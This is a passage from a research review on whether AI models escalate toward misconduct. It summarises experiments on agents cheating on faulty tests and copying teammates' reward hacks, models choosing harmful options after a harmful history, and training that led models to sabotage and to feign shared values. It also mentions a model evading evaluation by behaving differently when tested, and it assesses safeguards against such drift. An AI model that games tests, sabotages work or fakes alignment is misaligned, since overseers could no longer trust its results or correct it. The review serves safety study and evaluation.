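These changes are far larger than those psychologists find in people. Most of the change also occurred when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that context may explain this part, because a model that has just produced a page of praise is likely to continue in the same tone.

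They argue that context can't explain why choice made a difference, and see this as a sign of something that functions like a self. Better essays didn't explain it, since controlling for another model's ratings of the essays did not reduce the effect. But the offer of a choice was also part of the context. A favourable rating of Putin follows more naturally in a transcript where someone freely chooses to praise him than in one where they are ordered to.

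In the large replication with students in 39 laboratories, choice made no difference. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like those students, perhaps because it had learned from the textbooks. Learning from published accounts may also explain the results of a 2023 experiment described in *PAVE* (2026), in which GPT models played Milgram's participants and gave a stranger increasingly strong shocks. Lehr's experiment with GPT-4o also involved only one step and no victim, and it measured the change within the same conversation.

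### Does one harmful act lead to another?

Persuasion over several turns can get some models to do things they would refuse if someone asked directly. But that doesn't show whether a model's own earlier acts matter.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) came closer to testing this, with 100 short scenarios and 17 models. In one scenario, the model reads that it has joined a chat to get leaked exam questions, paid for them, and used them to plan its studying. It then has to choose whether to tell the instructor, ask for an official ruling, quietly keep using the questions, or share the answers with friends.

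Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never picked a harmful option when given a record of three harmful acts and only a neutral instruction to choose. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked one 76% of the time, but 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

He then added one sentence telling the models to stay consistent with the history. The four models that had never chosen harm now chose it between 91% and 98% of the time. After a harmless history, the same sentence led no model to choose harm more than 8% of the time, so the instruction had this effect only after earlier harm. For GPT-5.5, one harmful act in the history made almost no difference, but two raised the rate of harmful choices to 76%.

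A preference for consistency may explain the foot-in-the-door effect in people, but here the instruction supplied that preference. The models were probably following the instruction, which is still worrying but doesn't mean their values had changed.

The models also escalated less than one might expect. Each scenario had one option that continued the harm, scored 7, and another that made it worse, scored 10. Under the instruction to be consistent, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose one of the two. Its average score was 7.6, so it chose the worse one only a fifth of the time. Judging by its average, Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose the worse one.

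The models had not actually done any of the earlier acts, but were given a history in which they had. The neutral instruction always came with a harmful history, so we can't tell how often Gemini would have chosen harm without one.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Cheating on the tests is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

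When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, but several other models behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

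Agents seem to have learned from the record both that the system tolerated cheating and how to do it. They were more likely to copy a cheat marked "accepted" than the same cheat marked "rejected". But when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

If agents learned by doing in Staub's sense, their own past cheating should affect them more than someone else's, but Vaid found the reverse. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, but all 84 copied the identical cheat when it came from a teammate. The agents were imitating rather than learning by doing, and they didn't escalate, since the second cheat was no worse than the first.

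The experiments fit Staub's ideas about bystanders much better. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the system had accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked "accepted", cheating reached 30% after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

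Seeing a cheat could also make agents more likely to cheat on a different problem. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### When training changes the model

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a sequence of increasingly serious kinds of gaming. This is closer to Staub's continuum than anything described so far, because the model changed and the steps got worse. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models generalised from simple gaming to tampering directly with the reward. Standard countermeasures did not remove this behaviour. However, the models rarely tampered, and the setting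 was artificial. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on reward hacking as only weak support for the idea that AI systems could escape human control.

To show that the order of the steps mattered, researchers would need to train similar models on the same examples in random order. If those models tampered just as often, they would have learned a general tendency to game, and working up to tampering would have made no difference.

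Most later work has studied how models generalise from training that doesn't proceed in steps. As Kaplan (2026) recounts in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little effect when the examples presented it as serving an educational purpose.

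That exception resembles Zuckerman's result with people who were paid for a small favour. The educational purpose may have given the model an outside reason for the code, as the money gave those people an outside reason for the favour. The parallel may be superficial, though, because a model can learn which kind of text goes with which kind of request without having any view of itself.

Betley's model learned from examples the researchers gave it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own actions, because training strengthens whichever ones earn a high score. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025, using coding tasks from the company's real training. According to Kaplan, a model that learned to cheat on these tasks also showed misalignment on six other tests, which included sabotage and pretending to share its developers' values. Further safety training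 on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

This is the best evidence that a narrow kind of misconduct can lead to more serious kinds in an AI system. But it doesn't show gradual escalation, because the model didn't have to commit moderate wrongs before committing sabotage. Cheating seems to have changed the model's general tendencies at once.

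The effect also varies. In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the study with openly available models. The two teams' results differed, according to *Research note on negated reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models can learn to cheat without becoming badly misaligned in other ways.

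Other studies looked at how cheating spreads. *Countdown-Code* found that a model could pick up reward hacking when only 1% of its training examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning made the cheating more common and extended it to other tasks. This is a little like a foot in the door, since a small amount of bad data prepared the model to cheat more later. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on some exploits became more likely to use others they had not seen, but the Qwen models did so only when asked to cheat. Training that improves reasoning can also increase gaming, by 32% to 170% in the four pairs of models compared in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026).

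### How much harmful training does it take?

Kaplan measured this in October 2026. He trained copies of two small models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked the models about other subjects, such as whether they would accept more power or resources than a task needed. The table shows how much less often these copies gave the acceptable answer than a copy trained only on good medical advice.

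| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

When the Qwen model could reason step by step before answering, it seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful. With reasoning switched off, it declined steadily, and the decline was clearly detectable from 50%. Even a few sentences of reasoning masked most of the change. Kaplan found that the model rarely reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then hid it.

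Reasoning may restore the influence of the model's original safety training. Another possible explanation is that the harmful examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason. Either way, the change was in the weights and would appear whenever someone turned reasoning off to save money.

Each row of the table is a separate copy of the model, trained once on a fixed mixture, so the steady decline doesn't show one model getting worse in small steps. The results show how the amount of harmful data matters, but not whether mildly harmful training prepares a model for worse. Researchers could test that by training one copy on gradually worse answers and another on the same answers in random order. Unlike the equivalent experiment on people, this would be fairly inexpensive and wouldn't harm anyone.

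Kaplan also gave the unmodified Qwen model a conversation containing 100 harmful medical exchanges, written as though the model had given the advice. This caused no detectable drift, and the model gave no harmful answers to new medical questions, though it sometimes reasoned for so long that it never answered. Having the exchanges in the conversation therefore had much less effect than training on them. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning switched on, which had also hidden most of the effect of training.

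### Which safeguards work?

Some developers publish a constitution, which describes how their models should behave and includes prohibitions that no instruction or argument is supposed to override. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, has a short list of these, including one against helping to create biological weapons. In principle, such a prohibition works like the fixed limit in the numerical model.

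There is little direct evidence on whether these prohibitions prevent drift. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules throughout Vaid's experiments, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and could not say which part of its training was responsible. Vaid also cites other researchers' finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios, one sentence about consistency made two Claude models choose harm more than 90% of the time. Neither study tested the extreme acts that the absolute prohibitions cover. But Vaid's experiments do show that agents can break a written rule, since all of them had explicit instructions not to cheat and some still did.

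Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself has better support. The earlier version can serve as an outside reference because it has not gone through the same changes. Kaplan asked both versions the same questions and had another model judge the answers. The judge made mistakes, but if it makes the same mistakes about both versions, they largely cancel out. With 180 questions, the method could detect a change of about 3 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering, and about 6.5 to 11 points when it didn't.

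The comparison reveals drift only if people check the right scores under the right conditions. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although some of the individual scores did. The table also shows that a developer who tested only with reasoning switched on could approve a model that had changed a great deal. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it could pass any such comparison.

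Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to an assistant's saved notes. Their safeguard, StateGuard, compares the notes with the previous version after each conversation and undoes changes that look risky. With three models voting on each change, it cut the average harm score from 4.4–6.4 to below 0.15 and cost less than half a cent per conversation. Part of this reduction is to be expected, because the models checked for the same three problems that the score measures. But a version in which they checked only for future harm in general still cut the score to below 0.5.

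However, StateGuard also undid about half or more of the harmless changes, which would make an assistant annoying to use. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead. That might work, but users who get many of these requests may start approving them without reading them, which is also a kind of drift.

The simplest safeguard is to clear the context. When Vaid gave the second problem to fresh agents that had only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if it hadn't. When the same conversation continued, the figures were 70% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared with the conversation, which suggests that the agents had been following their context and had not changed in any lasting way. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that a model's own earlier replies can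 make its later answers less accurate, so a fresh start may also improve accuracy.

Clearing an agent's context can't undo a change in its weights, and it doesn't help if the agent then rereads the same bad notes. It also removes the record of what the agent has done. An agent that starts every day with an empty context could end up like the self-torturer with amnesia, unless someone else keeps track of where its decisions are leading.
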